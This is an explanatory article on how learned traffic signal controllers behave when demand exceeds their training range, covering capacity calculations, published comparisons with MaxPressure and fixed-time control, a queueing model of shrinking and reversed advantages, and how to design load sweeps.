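# Learned traffic controllers under demand above their training range: testing, diagnosing and reporting load failures

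## Traffic signals, queues and controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A traffic signal divides the time at a junction among streams of vehicles whose paths cross. Most signals follow a timetable or a simple rule based on vehicle detectors. Researchers have also built controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs a simulated junction repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts it towards decisions that score well. These learned controllers generally beat the older methods in simulation. Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, object that most studies measure the gain at a single level of demand. With more traffic than it was trained on, a learned controller can lose this advantage, or let queues grow without limit at a volume that a simple rule could still serve.

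### Green time and capacity

*Throughput Optimal Distributed Traffic Signal Control* (Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues, 2014) defines a phase as a combination of movements that have the right of way at the same time. For example, east–west through traffic might form one phase and north–south through traffic another. A cycle is one full round of the phases.

Engineers call the part of each cycle when no traffic moves lost time. It occurs because drivers take a moment to react to a green light and the junction has to empty before crossing traffic can start. The time that remains is the effective green time. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, recommends a default of 2.0 seconds for start-up lost time, according to the traffic software centre McTrans. *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), allows about 5 seconds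 per phase for the change of signal.

Saturation flow is the hourly flow that a group of lanes could carry if its light were green all the time, as the Oregon Department of Transportation puts it in its *Analysis Procedures Manual* (2025). FHWA's usual figure is 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane. A real light is green for only part of the cycle, so for each lane:

capacity = saturation flow × effective green time ÷ cycle length

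The volume-to-capacity ratio (v/c) is demand divided by capacity, as in the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024).

In a simple example, a main road and a side road cross, each one-way with a single lane. The signal has two phases and a 60-second cycle, and each phase loses 5 seconds. The remaining 50 seconds of effective green are split into 30 for the main road and 20 for the side road. With a saturation flow of 1,900 vehicles an hour, the main road's capacity is 1,900 × 30 ÷ 60 = 950 vehicles an hour, and the side road's is 633. If demand is 800 vehicles an hour on the main road and 500 on the side road, the ratios of demand to capacity are 0.84 and 0.79, so the signal has enough capacity for both.

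If both demands rise by a quarter, to 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the main road receives 50 vehicles an hour more than it can discharge. Taking green time from the side road does not solve the problem, because the side road is already at 0.99 of its capacity. Lengthening the cycle to 90 seconds does, because the junction still loses only 10 seconds per cycle, and a green split of 49 and 31 seconds gives capacities of 1,034 and 654. The junction's capacity therefore depends on how often its signal changes, which matters a good deal for a controller that chooses its own switching times.

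Once v/c passes 1, demand exceeds throughput. Demand is the number of vehicles per hour that want to pass, and throughput is the number that leave. On the overloaded main road, demand is 1,000 and throughput is 950, so the queue grows by 50 vehicles an hour. Spillback occurs when a queue reaches back far enough to block the junction upstream. In a simulator, a queue may also fill the first road and leave vehicles waiting outside the modelled network. Song and colleagues give every entry road a reserve queue of unlimited size for these vehicles, and the number waiting there is the entry backlog. A delay figure that omits them makes an overloaded controller look better than it is.

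### Control by fixed rules

Heuristics are controllers that follow a fixed rule and need no training. The simplest is fixed-time control, in which engineers set the cycle length, the order of the phases and the green times in advance, usually from past traffic counts. Many cities use separate plans for different times of day. Fixed-time control needs no detectors, but it cannot adjust to unplanned changes in traffic, as the FHWA *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* notes.

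Actuated control uses detectors to decide when a green ends. After a phase's minimum green, each arriving vehicle extends the green until a long enough gap appears in the traffic or the phase reaches its maximum while someone is waiting on another approach. Some researchers use the name for other rules that respond to traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) compares a learned controller with an "actuated" one that sets the green between 15 and 60 seconds in proportion to the queue, reaching the maximum at 50 halted vehicles.

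MaxPressure control was adapted from a method for deciding which links in a radio network should transmit. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation in three steps. For each movement, the controller subtracts the queue on the road ahead, weighted by the shares of traffic that turn each way, from the queue waiting to enter it. It multiplies the difference by the movement's saturation flow and adds up the results for every movement in a phase. The phase with the largest total gets the green. If ten vehicles wait on a main road with nine on the road beyond, and six wait on a side road with an empty exit, the differences are one and six, so with equal saturation flows the side road goes first. The rule needs no forecast of demand, and in an idealised model with unlimited room on every road, it keeps queues bounded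 whenever any controller could.

### Training a controller in simulation

A learned controller replaces the rule with a policy, usually a neural network that maps traffic measurements to a signal decision. In Alsaqabi's study of a four-way junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, the policy receives the number of halted vehicles and their accumulated waiting time for each lane, plus the current phase and how long it has run. It sets the length of the green, between 15 and 60 seconds. The phase order and the 3-second yellow stay fixed.

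After each decision the simulator moves the traffic forward and computes a reward, a single number that rates the result:

reward = 0.3 × vehicles served − 0.3 × vehicles queued − 0.3 × waiting time ÷ 10

Alsaqabi divides the penalties by the number of lanes and limits the reward to between −100 and 100, so that extreme values do not destabilise training. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to estimate the reward that should follow from each situation. It makes decisions that turned out better than the estimate more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each change. After 500,000 training steps, Alsaqabi freezes the policy, which still responds to current traffic but no longer learns.

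In Song and colleagues' design, the controller at each junction in a row decides every 17 seconds whether to keep the current phase or switch, and its reward is the negative of the queue length. The policy in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) chooses among eight pairs of compatible phases and is penalised for the delay of every vehicle on the approaches.

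All of these designs need a demand profile, the simulator's schedule for releasing vehicles. Alsaqabi builds it from hourly counts by sensors under the road, and each training episode replays 24 hours with random variation in the arrival times. Kwesiga and colleagues train one model on a single pattern of origins and destinations and another on three patterns. Song and colleagues use one setting, 700 vehicles an hour from each direction, close to the most that MaxPressure could handle on the same road.

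The demand profile sets the training range, which consists of the volumes, turning patterns and peak shapes used in training. Volumes and turning shares help determine which queues form, and the algorithm corrects the policy only on queues that occur during training. For a queue longer than any in training, the policy still outputs a green time, but no reward has tested that choice. Queue length also depends on the policy itself. An untrained policy handles even moderate traffic badly, so early training probably includes some long queues at ordinary volumes. Those queues result from bad control rather than heavy arrivals, and the right response to them may differ.

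A percentage increase in demand can be a misleading measure of how far a test goes beyond this range. Alsaqabi raises demand by 15 percent, finds that the gains persist, and reports improvements over the full 24 hours. But a mid-morning hour scaled up by 15 percent may look much like an ordinary rush hour, and only the busiest hours are sure to exceed the volumes met in training.

Turning patterns can fall outside the training range even when total volume doesn't rise. Kwesiga and colleagues kept v/c between 0.5 and 1.05 in all their patterns. On the pattern least like its training data, the model trained on one pattern produced longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight or turning left. The model trained on three patterns did better than actuated control on most movements. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had retimed the actuated signal for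 the test pattern but had not retrained the learned models.

### The training range and the capacity region

The edge of the training range depends on how the controller was built, while capacity depends on the road and how the controller uses it. Song and colleagues define a controller's capacity region as the set of demand combinations at which it keeps queues stable. At the example junction with a 60-second cycle and freely adjustable green times, the region contains every pair of demands that adds up to less than 1,583 vehicles an hour. A 90-second cycle raises this limit to 1,689. Longer cycles bring the limit closer to 1,900, but it never reaches that figure because some lost time always remains.

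The junction also has a capacity region, which covers the demands that at least one signal plan could serve. Beyond it, no control policy or optimisation of the timings can keep up, as Li and Jabari (2018) stress in *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks*. A controller's region always lies inside the junction's and may be much smaller. In the set-up of Song and colleagues, each switch takes 2 seconds of amber, so a policy that switches at every decision has green for 15 seconds in every 17, or 88 percent of the time, while one that switches at every third decision has green for 96 percent.

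A learned controller's capacity region, the set of demands over which it stays stable, need not match its training range, so demand outside that range does not by itself mean failure. Song and colleagues trained their controllers at a single demand setting, but the controllers stayed stable over a substantially larger set of demands than MaxPressure did. In the same group's earlier study of one junction, *Capacity Region Evaluation for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller also had a larger capacity region than a fixed-time controller, and that region stayed within the theoretical maximum.

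Suppose training at the example junction covered demands of up to 800 vehicles an hour on the main road and 500 on the side road. The table gives v/c for the whole junction when green time is shared in proportion to demand.

| Demand, main + side (vehicles per hour) | v/c, 60-second cycle | v/c, 90-second cycle | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 + 500 | 0.82 | 0.77 | Inside the training range and below capacity |
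| 1,000 + 625 | 1.03 | 0.96 | Above the training range, below the junction's capacity |
| 1,200 + 750 | 1.23 | 1.15 | Above what any signal plan can serve |

At 800 and 500, any sensible controller keeps up, and a comparison comes down to who waits how long.

At 1,000 and 625, a workable plan exists, so if a queue keeps growing, the controller is the cause. A policy whose training favoured short greens, which suit lighter traffic, would have too little capacity here, while a 90-second timetable would have enough. Tests of learned controllers are most informative in this band.

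At 1,200 and 750, the two demands add up to 1,950, more than the 1,900 that could cross if the junction lost no time. Queues grow under every controller, and delay grows with them for as long as the overload lasts. Song and colleagues therefore argue that average travel times are worth comparing only where all the controllers are stable. Differences between controllers may also shrink in this band. Kwesiga and colleagues observe that well above capacity most phases run to their maximum green, so learned and actuated control both behave much like fixed-time control. The choice of controller can still affect throughput and where the queue stands. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* describes how engineers who can no longer clear the queues try to limit the damage, for instance by keeping a queue off a motorway.

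All this applies to sustained demand. A short peak above capacity leaves a queue that clears afterwards. With the 90-second cycle, half an hour at 1,200 and 750 adds about 130 vehicles to the queue, which clears in about 20 minutes once demand falls back to 800 and 500. A training profile can include such a peak, so a controller may well have met demand above capacity in training, but only briefly.

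### Shrinking advantage, reversed advantage and unbounded queues

The advantage of a learned controller is its relative lead over a named heuristic on a named measure at the same demand. For delay:

advantage = (heuristic's delay − learned controller's delay) ÷ heuristic's delay

Researchers have to name the heuristic they compare a controller against, because the reported reduction in delay depends on it. Alsaqabi's controller cut average delay by 46 percent compared with fixed-time control and by 34 percent compared with a queue-based rule, on the same traffic.

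A shrinking advantage means that the learned controller still performs better, but by a smaller percentage as demand rises. The time saved per driver can still grow. If the controller cuts delay from 40 seconds to 30 at moderate demand and from 80 to 66 at high demand, its advantage drops from 25 percent to 17.5 percent, but each driver saves 14 seconds instead of 10.

The learned controller's advantage is reversed when the heuristic does better. The crossover load is the demand at which the advantage reaches zero. Queues may remain stable on both sides of the crossover, so a reversal may mean only that drivers wait longer under the learned controller than under the heuristic.

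Al Asif and colleagues, following the usual theory, call a network stable if its expected total queue, averaged over time, stays below some finite number however long one waits. A network with long queues can therefore be stable. FHWA distinguishes heavy traffic, in which leftover queues grow and shrink, from oversaturated operation, in which they seem to grow without control. *C-MP* (2024) simulated several MaxPressure variants. With 6,336 vehicles an hour entering the network, the number inside stayed bounded under every variant, although one held far more vehicles than the rest. At 7,656 an hour, vehicles kept accumulating under every variant except C-MP, which remained stable. None of these controllers was learned, but the same test applies to a neural network.

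A load failure is either a reversed advantage or queues that grow under the learned controller at a demand the heuristic can serve. The two do not always occur together. At 1,000 and 625 vehicles an hour, the queues at the example junction with its 60-second cycle grow by only about a dozen vehicles in the first 15 minutes. A learned controller whose queues grew that slowly could still have a lower average delay than the heuristic in a short test.

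## What published tests at higher demand have found

As demand rose, the learned controller's advantage over heuristics grew in some published tests and shrank in others, and in a few a heuristic came to outperform it. Much of this variation is because the tests exceeded the training range by different amounts and used different heuristics.

### Advantages that grew

Alsaqabi trained a controller on typical weekday traffic in Kuwait, then ran the frozen policy with all volumes 15 percent lower and 15 percent higher. Its average delay rose only slightly, from 26.3 seconds per vehicle at the low volume to 27.2 at the training volume and 29.4 at the high one. Under Alsaqabi's queue-based rule, delay rose from 35.8 seconds to 41.5 and then 46.8. The learned controller's advantage therefore grew from 26.4 percent to 34.4 and then 37.1 percent.

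In the same study, Alsaqabi also ran a weekday-trained policy on weekend traffic, which adds two points to this curve. The policy's advantage over the queue-based rule was 25.2 percent on Friday and 33.8 percent on Saturday. Across the five tests, the advantage was larger whenever the delay under the rule was longer, rising from 25.2 percent at a delay of 34.7 seconds to 37.1 percent at 46.8 seconds.

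The policy's advantage over fixed-time control was 39.3 percent at the low volume, 46.3 percent at the training volume and 43.5 percent at the high volume. It shrank above the training volume, while the advantage over the queue-based rule grew, so the apparent trend depends on which baseline and volumes are reported.

Alsaqabi chose 15 percent to keep demand within the junction's capacity. At the training volume, all three controllers passed almost the same number of vehicles, about 36,225 a day, so none of them was overloaded for long. The results are good evidence about moderate errors in a traffic forecast, but they don't show what would happen with a third more traffic.

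*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) tested lower demand and found the same trend. With demand cut by 30 percent, the gaps between the methods narrowed until the best learned controller was only slightly better than actuated control, because there is little delay to remove in light traffic.

### A lead that rose and then fell

*Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination* (Su, Sun and Deng, 2026) tested a controller called MADT at demands inside and above its training range. MADT is a decision transformer, a neural network that learns from recorded runs instead of by trial and error. It takes the recent history of traffic and signal decisions and a target score, and predicts the decisions that would go with that score. It was trained on 1,000 simulated hours of MaxPressure control for each road network. Demand was 300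 vehicles per hour per lane in 70 percent of the recordings, 400 in 20 percent and 200 in 10 percent.

The table gives average travel times in seconds on a grid of 16 junctions. CoLight is another learned controller, in which each junction also takes account of its neighbours.

| Demand (vehicles per hour per lane) | MaxPressure | CoLight | MADT | MADT's lead over CoLight | MADT's lead over MaxPressure |
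|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 312.4 | 298.6 | 285.2 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| 300 | 445.2 | 402.3 | 378.4 | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| 400 | 628.5 | 582.1 | 534.8 | 8.1% | 14.9% |

Su and colleagues emphasise MADT's growing lead over CoLight and conclude that MADT helps most when roads are busiest. But its lead over MaxPressure, the only heuristic in the table, stopped growing between 300 and 400 vehicles per hour per lane. At 600, which is 50 percent above the highest training demand, its lead over CoLight fell to 2.3 percent. Su and colleagues attribute this to gridlock that no signal timing could prevent, and to recordings that contained no examples of holding traffic back. The comparison at 600 is with another learned controller, so it does not show whether MADT still beat MaxPressure there.

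The 15 percent lead at 300 is also somewhat doubtful. In the main experiment on this grid, 4,398 vehicles an hour completed their trips under MADT and 3,845 under MaxPressure. If queues had been stable under both controllers, the 67 seconds of extra travel time under MaxPressure would have left only about 80 more vehicles on the road at the end of the hour, but the gap in completed trips was 553. Queues were probably already growing under MaxPressure. If so, part of the 15 percent reflects how overloaded MaxPressure was, and Song and colleagues advise against this kind of comparison.

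Su and colleagues also simulated lane closures and sudden spikes in demand. MADT's performance worsened by 12 to 18 percent compared with normal conditions, and MaxPressure's by 8 to 10 percent. MADT's larger drop is not surprising, because the recordings contained no incidents.

MADT can slow by a larger percentage than MaxPressure during incidents and still have the shorter travel time. At medium demand, MADT's travel time is 378.4 seconds and MaxPressure's is 445.2. In the pairing of the two ranges least favourable to MADT, these would rise by 18 percent to 446.5 seconds and by 8 percent to 480.8, leaving MADT about 7 percent ahead. In the most favourable pairing, it would be 13.5 percent ahead. MADT's time would have to rise by 27 percent to match MaxPressure's 480.8 seconds. These are illustrative calculations, not measured results, since the percentages for incidents may come from other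 networks or demands.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) suggests that policies trained on ordinary traffic may handle moderate disruptions better than policies trained on incidents, which can overfit to the particular closures they were trained on.

### Reversals under sustained demand

The clearest reversal is in Ceton's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Traffic Signal Control*. Ceton trained a PPO controller at a four-way junction with 300 vehicles an hour in each through lane and 150 in each turning lane. (The thesis gives the total as 1,800 an hour, but its four through lanes and eight turning lanes add up to 2,400.) Ceton then raised every flow by 33%, 67% and 100%, and ran each controller for 20 episodes of about 50 minutes.

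The table gives the median time loss in seconds per vehicle, the extra time a trip takes compared with an empty road. The last column shows a version of MaxPressure that holds every green for at least 13 seconds. Ceton added it after noticing that the ordinary version changed phase too often.

| Demand relative to training | Learned controller | Fixed-time | MaxPressure | MaxPressure with 13-second minimum |
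|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.0 | 38.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| 133% | 80.3 | 78.1 | 98.1 | 41.4 |
| 167% | 107.0 | 82.2 | 121.7 | 78.5 |
| 200% | 116.4 | 87.1 | 134.3 | 99.6 |

At the training demand, the learned controller in Ceton's simulations beat every other controller. With a third more traffic, its time loss tripled, and its 32 percent lead over fixed-time control became a 3 percent deficit. It went from 18 percent ahead of MaxPressure with the longer minimum green to almost twice that controller's time loss. But its lead over ordinary MaxPressure grew from 6 percent to 18 percent. If Ceton had used only the ordinary version of MaxPressure, the learned controller's advantage would have appeared to increase with congestion.

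At 133 percent of training demand, the number of vehicles in the simulation also kept rising under the learned controller, while it stayed low and steady under MaxPressure with the 13-second minimum. The run ended with 100 seconds without new arrivals, after which a median of 64 vehicles remained under the learned controller and 2 or 3 under that version of MaxPressure. This is a load failure on both counts, because the learned controller's advantage reversed and its queues grew.

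The comparison with fixed-time control is less reliable, because time loss leaves out the entry backlog. Dividing total travel time by average trip time gives a rough vehicle count. At 167 percent of training demand, the count is about 2,840 under fixed-time control, 2,950 under the learned controller and 3,260 under MaxPressure with the longer minimum. Some of fixed-time control's lower delay may therefore come from admitting fewer vehicles. That explanation does not apply to MaxPressure with the longer minimum, which handled more vehicles than the learned controller and delayed them less.

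The narrow training range only partly explained the original policy's poor performance in heavy traffic. Ceton trained further policies at each of the three higher volumes, and two more on volumes that changed at random during training. Those trained on a higher fixed volume did much better than the original policy in heavy traffic, but worse at the original volume. Ceton then compared three of the new policies with a version of MaxPressure whose minimum green time increased with traffic. This heuristic beat all three at every demand above the original one, including the demand at which one of them had trained.

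### Short spikes

Ceton's test of a sudden spike gave a different ranking. The test tripled four of the flows for five minutes, adding about 150 vehicles, and then returned them to normal. The learned controller brought the number of vehicles back to a steady level in about 550 seconds, while ordinary MaxPressure took about 800. Fixed-time control never recovered and settled at around 60 vehicles, twice the learned controller's level.

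The thesis presents this as evidence that the learned controller handles disturbances well. The result supports that for short disturbances, because the policy has spare capacity to clear the extra vehicles once the spike ends, but a sustained rise has no such recovery period. The comparison also left out MaxPressure with the 13-second minimum, the heuristic that had done best with a third more traffic.

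### When the heuristic breaks first

Heuristics can also fail as demand rises, and the learned controller's advantage then grows largely because the heuristics perform worse. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) trained a controller called RGLight on small, randomly generated road networks without any surge in demand. They then tested it on a network it had not been trained on, first with one vehicle entering every four seconds and then with one every two seconds.

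When traffic doubled, RGLight's reduction in delay relative to fixed-time control shrank from 69 percent to 38 percent, while its reduction relative to a greedy rule grew from 36 percent to 60 percent. The greedy rule's delay rose from about half that of fixed-time control to about one and a half times as much.

A possible reason is that the greedy rule moves to the next phase whenever stopped vehicles outnumber moving ones on the roads into the junction. In heavy traffic they usually do, so the rule probably keeps switching and loses much of its green time.

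The results also depend on the measure used. In the same runs where RGLight's advantage over fixed-time control shrank in delay, it grew from 58 to 64 percent in travel time. Shi and colleagues record a travel time only when a vehicle reaches its destination, but their delay figure adds up the lost speed of every vehicle on the road at each moment. Many vehicles in an overloaded network never arrive, so they count toward delay but not travel time.

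### A change of pattern instead of volume

All the tests above raised or lowered volumes. Kwesiga and colleagues also changed where the traffic came from and where it was going. Each of their demand patterns is a table of hourly flows from every entry to every exit, and they measure how alike two tables are with the structural similarity index, which engineers developed for comparing images. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, its usual form is:

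similarity = [2 × m₁ × m₂ ÷ (m₁² + m₂²)] × [2 × c ÷ (v₁ + v₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average flows in the two tables, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and c is the covariance, which is high when the same movements are busy in both tables. Identical tables score 1. Kwesiga and colleagues report 1 minus this score, so a larger number means a greater difference.

One model trained on pattern A alone cut delay on that pattern by 11 to 30 percent, depending on the movement, compared with an actuated signal timed for the same traffic. The model still beat actuated control on most movements under pattern E, which differs from A by 0.216. It fell behind actuated control on the two eastbound movements under pattern D, which differs from A by 0.603, the largest difference in the set.

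A second model, trained on patterns A, B and C, kept its advantage on the busier movements of pattern D. On two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each, its delays were slightly longer than those under actuated control. The reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so neglecting a movement that few drivers use has little effect on it.

Kwesiga and colleagues credit the variety of the training patterns. But pattern B differs from D by only 0.349, so the second model had also trained on traffic closer to the test traffic. A model trained on B alone would help separate the two explanations.

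The v/c ratio stayed between 0.5 and 1.05 in every pattern, so an extreme total load did not cause the reversal on pattern D. Kwesiga and colleagues set the upper limit because controllers behave alike when demand is well above capacity. They set the lower limit because minimum green times determine most of the timing in lighter traffic, which leaves little for an adaptive controller to adjust.

The similarity index cannot replace the v/c ratio as a measure of load. If every flow in a table rises by 15 percent, each of the two factors in the formula falls only to about 0.99, so the old and new tables differ by 0.02. Doubling every flow would take most junctions from comfortable operation to severe overload, yet the difference is 0.36, well below the 0.603 between patterns A and D.

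### Language models at high volumes

Some recent controllers use a language model, which reads a written description of the queues at a junction and chooses the next signal phase. Some tests of these controllers used very high traffic volumes, but these tests are weaker evidence about performance under load than readers might expect from the volumes.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (2025) introduces REG-TSC, a language model fine-tuned on simulated traffic. REG-TSC and several reinforcement-learning controllers were trained on a scenario from Hangzhou, in which 81 vehicles a minute enter a network of 19 junctions, and then tested on one from Beijing's Yizhuang district with 351 vehicles a minute. Vehicles entered the Yizhuang network for only half an hour, and the average wait was 341 seconds under REG-TSC and more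 than 775 seconds under the reinforcement-learning controllers.

Demand was more than four times as high, but the network had 177 junctions. The number of vehicles entering per junction fell from 4.3 a minute to 2.0, although each trip probably crosses more junctions in a larger network. The test therefore changed the road layout at least as much as the load. Some of the competitors had also done badly before the move. In the Hangzhou scenario, vehicles waited an average of 793 seconds under CoLight and 176 under MPLight, another learned controller. The test included no heuristic, so it is unknown whether MaxPressure would have done better than any of the learned controllers.

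*A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, could not complete a high-demand run on Hangzhou data, even when it received forecasts of the queues. After fine-tuning on examples of signal decisions, it finished the run with an average travel time of 304 seconds, and adding a second language model as a critic reduced this to 298. The same Llama model completed a Hangzhou scenario in the REG-TSC experiments, with an average travel time of 350 seconds. The instructions and the simulation set-up differed, and either could explain the failure, so it does not establish that language models without fine-tuning break down under heavy load.

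*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a third system, which does include heuristics and combines a language model with a neural network that forecasts traffic. Under balanced demand, the average wait was 29.8 seconds, 30 percent less than under fixed-time control and 19 percent less than under a rule-based controller. The gains were larger when traffic peaked in one direction or surged suddenly. This agrees with the Kuwait results and Ceton's spike test.

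The REG-TSC experiments also included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Language models have improved so much since then that their results are a poor guide to how a current model would perform at the same junctions.

### How the findings fit together

A simple model of a queue can produce all of these outcomes. Vehicles arrive at random, one server deals with them one at a time, the service times are also random, and there is unlimited room to wait. As long as demand stays below capacity, the long-run average is:

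mean number in system = demand ÷ (capacity − demand)

The denominator is the spare capacity, and when it is small, a minor difference in capacity between two controllers has a large effect on the average. Suppose that a heuristic can serve 1,000 vehicles an hour and a learned controller 1,050. At a demand of 800, the averages are 800 ÷ 200 = 4 vehicles for the heuristic and 800 ÷ 250 = 3.2 for the learned controller, which is 20 percent lower. At 950, they are 19 and 9.5, a difference of 50 percent. The gap widens because the heuristic is closer to its limit, not because the learned controller has improved.

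With a little algebra, the advantage in this model is:

advantage = (learned controller's capacity − heuristic's capacity) ÷ (learned controller's capacity − demand)

The same percentages apply to the average time in the system, because that is the mean number divided by demand.

The result reverses if the learned controller has slightly less capacity than the heuristic. With a capacity of 980 vehicles an hour, it is 11 percent worse than the heuristic at a demand of 800 and 67 percent worse at 950. To lead at ordinary volumes, as Ceton's controller did, it needs another strength, such as turning the light green just as a group of vehicles arrives. Suppose this timing cuts its average number of vehicles by a fifth at every demand. The table compares both learned controllers with the heuristic.

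| Demand (vehicles per hour) | Heuristic, capacity 1,000 | Learned, capacity 1,050 | Advantage | Learned, capacity 980 with better timing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.8 | 17% |
| 800 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20% | 3.6 | 11% |
| 900 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 33% | 9.0 | 0% |
| 950 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 50% | 25.3 | −33% |

The learned controller has better timing and appears stronger than the heuristic in light traffic. Above the crossover load of 900 vehicles an hour, the heuristic performs better. From 980 vehicles an hour, the learned controller's queue grows without limit, while the heuristic's queue remains bounded.

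Ceton's results fit this account if the learned controller's capacity lay between those of the two versions of MaxPressure. As traffic increased, it would then outperform the ordinary version by a growing margin and fall behind the version with longer greens. The signal timings make this plausible. The shortest green that Ceton's learned controller could choose was 7 seconds, which, followed by 3 seconds of yellow, gives green for 70 percent of the time. A 13-second green with the same yellow gives 81 percent.

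The Kuwait results resemble the case of the controller with the higher capacity, although Alsaqabi did not measure capacity. The model also applies to single movements. If a policy gives eastbound traffic too little green, as Kwesiga and colleagues' first model may have done on pattern D, that direction can have very little spare capacity even though the junction as a whole has enough.

Above capacity the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. The backlog is then roughly the excess of demand over capacity, multiplied by how long the overload has lasted. If the learned controller has a capacity of 1,050 vehicles per hour and the other controller has 1,000, an hour at a demand of 1,100 leaves backlogs of 50 and 100 vehicles, so the learned controller's backlog is 50 percent smaller. At a demand of 1,200 the backlogs are 150 and 200, and the learned controller's is 25 percent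 smaller. At 1,500 it is only 10 percent smaller.

A learned controller's advantage can therefore grow as demand approaches capacity and shrink beyond it, without any change in how well the policy handles the traffic. MADT's lead over CoLight followed this pattern, rising to 8.1 percent and then falling to 2.3 percent. *LightSim* (2026) reports a similar decline, with a learned controller doing 2.7 times better than fixed-time control at a v/c ratio of 1.0 and 1.4 times better at 1.3. A shrinking lead in an overloaded network is weak evidence that a policy handles unfamiliar queues badly. Ceton's result at 133 percent of training demand is much stronger evidence, because a heuristic kept the same traffic under control.

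The percentages in the table would not apply to a real street, where signals release vehicles in bursts, traffic arrives in groups from the previous junction, and roads fill up. Spare capacity would still be important there, but few of these studies measured it for each controller. Song and colleagues did measure it, and their learned controllers had larger capacity regions than MaxPressure, so the model predicts that their advantage would grow as demand approached MaxPressure's limit.

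## Choosing the test loads and finding each controller's capacity

To measure spare capacity, an evaluator runs a load sweep. The trained policy stays frozen, and the evaluator runs it and each heuristic at a series of rising demands:

1. Record the training range.
2. Choose test demands inside that range, at its edge and beyond it.
3. Raise demand in steps until queues grow under every controller, including the heuristics.
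4. Add finer steps around the crossover load and around the demand at which each controller's queues start to grow.

Stopping as soon as the learned controller fails would leave the heuristics' limits unknown, and with them the size of the gap.

### The training range and the steps

Besides the average volume, the evaluator needs to record the lowest and highest flow on each movement, the turning shares, the length of the longest peak and how fast demand rose.

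Random arrivals make the training range wider than its nominal value. Song and colleagues trained at 700 vehicles an hour from each direction, but vehicles in their simulator arrive independently, so a quarter of an hour brings 175 from each direction on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Quarter-hours equivalent to 600 or 800 vehicles an hour therefore occur regularly in training. A test load of 750 would be unfamiliar if it lasted several hours, but hardly so if it lasted only fifteen minutes.

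In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately widened the training range by using three base volumes and changing each directional flow by up to 20 percent every 20 minutes. The range's upper limit is the highest base volume plus 20 percent. But each training episode lasted one hour, so no queue built up for longer than that.

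A rough estimate of the junction's capacity helps in choosing the test loads. At the example junction, the training range ended at 800 and 500 vehicles an hour. If the two flows grow in the same ratio, the junction can serve 122 percent of that demand with a 60-second cycle and just under 130 percent with a 90-second one. Tests at 80, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 percent would cover loads from below the training maximum to above capacity. If the learned controller leads at 110 percent and trails at 120, the next test is at 115 percent.

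The tests near capacity need the most computing time. According to *Improved Design of Queueing Simulation Experiments with Highly Heteroscedastic Responses*, both the mean and the variance of a simulated queue can rise sharply as load approaches capacity, so the best choice of test loads depends on that variability. Giving every step the same number of runs wastes computing time in light traffic and leaves the crossover load uncertain.

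Halving the interval also assumes that a controller which fails at one demand fails at every higher one. Leahu, Mandjes and Oprescu (2016) rely on a similar assumption in *A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multi-class Queueing Networks*. It holds for a wide class of queueing networks, but Mandjes, Patch and Walton (2016) warn in *Detecting Markov Chain Instability* that it isn't true in general, because in some networks faster service for one type of job makes the queues unstable. Nobody has proved the assumption for neural networks that control signals. A cautious evaluator therefore also tests a few demands well above the first failure and a few in the gaps below it.

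Mandjes and colleagues also give an algorithm that searches a set of demands for instability. It picks a demand at random and runs the simulation from the current queue, for longer if the queue is long. If the queue grows, the algorithm continues from there. If the queue shrinks, the algorithm usually goes back to the earlier queue and demand, and it is more likely to do so the more the queue has shrunk. When part of the set is unstable, the queue eventually grows in proportion to the simulated time. They tested the algorithm on five queueing models, none of them a road network, but it needs only a simulator that can start from a given queue.

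### Four ways of exceeding the training range

**Total volume.** The simplest test multiplies every flow by the same factor. It shows how much more traffic a controller can handle when the traffic pattern stays the same as in training, and the volume at which a heuristic starts to outperform it. Kwesiga and colleagues note that the few earlier studies that varied volume usually kept the turning shares fixed.

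Under uniform scaling, the same movement always reaches its limit first. With a 60-second cycle split into 30 and 20 seconds of green, the example junction can serve 950 vehicles an hour on the main road and 633 on the side road. Scaling both flows up by 15 percent gives 920 and 575, which are both within those limits. If the same 195 extra vehicles all arrive on the side road, the demands are 800 and 695, and the side-road queue grows by 62 vehicles an hour. The total is 1,495 in both cases, which is within the junction's capacity, but in the second case the controller has to move green time to the side road, and uniform scaling never tests whether it can.

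Leahu and colleagues' method suggests a systematic way to test how the turning pattern affects capacity. They fix the proportions between the flows and find the largest multiple of that pattern at which the queues are stable. They then repeat the search for other proportions and join the limits into a boundary. A uniform scaling test finds one point on that boundary.

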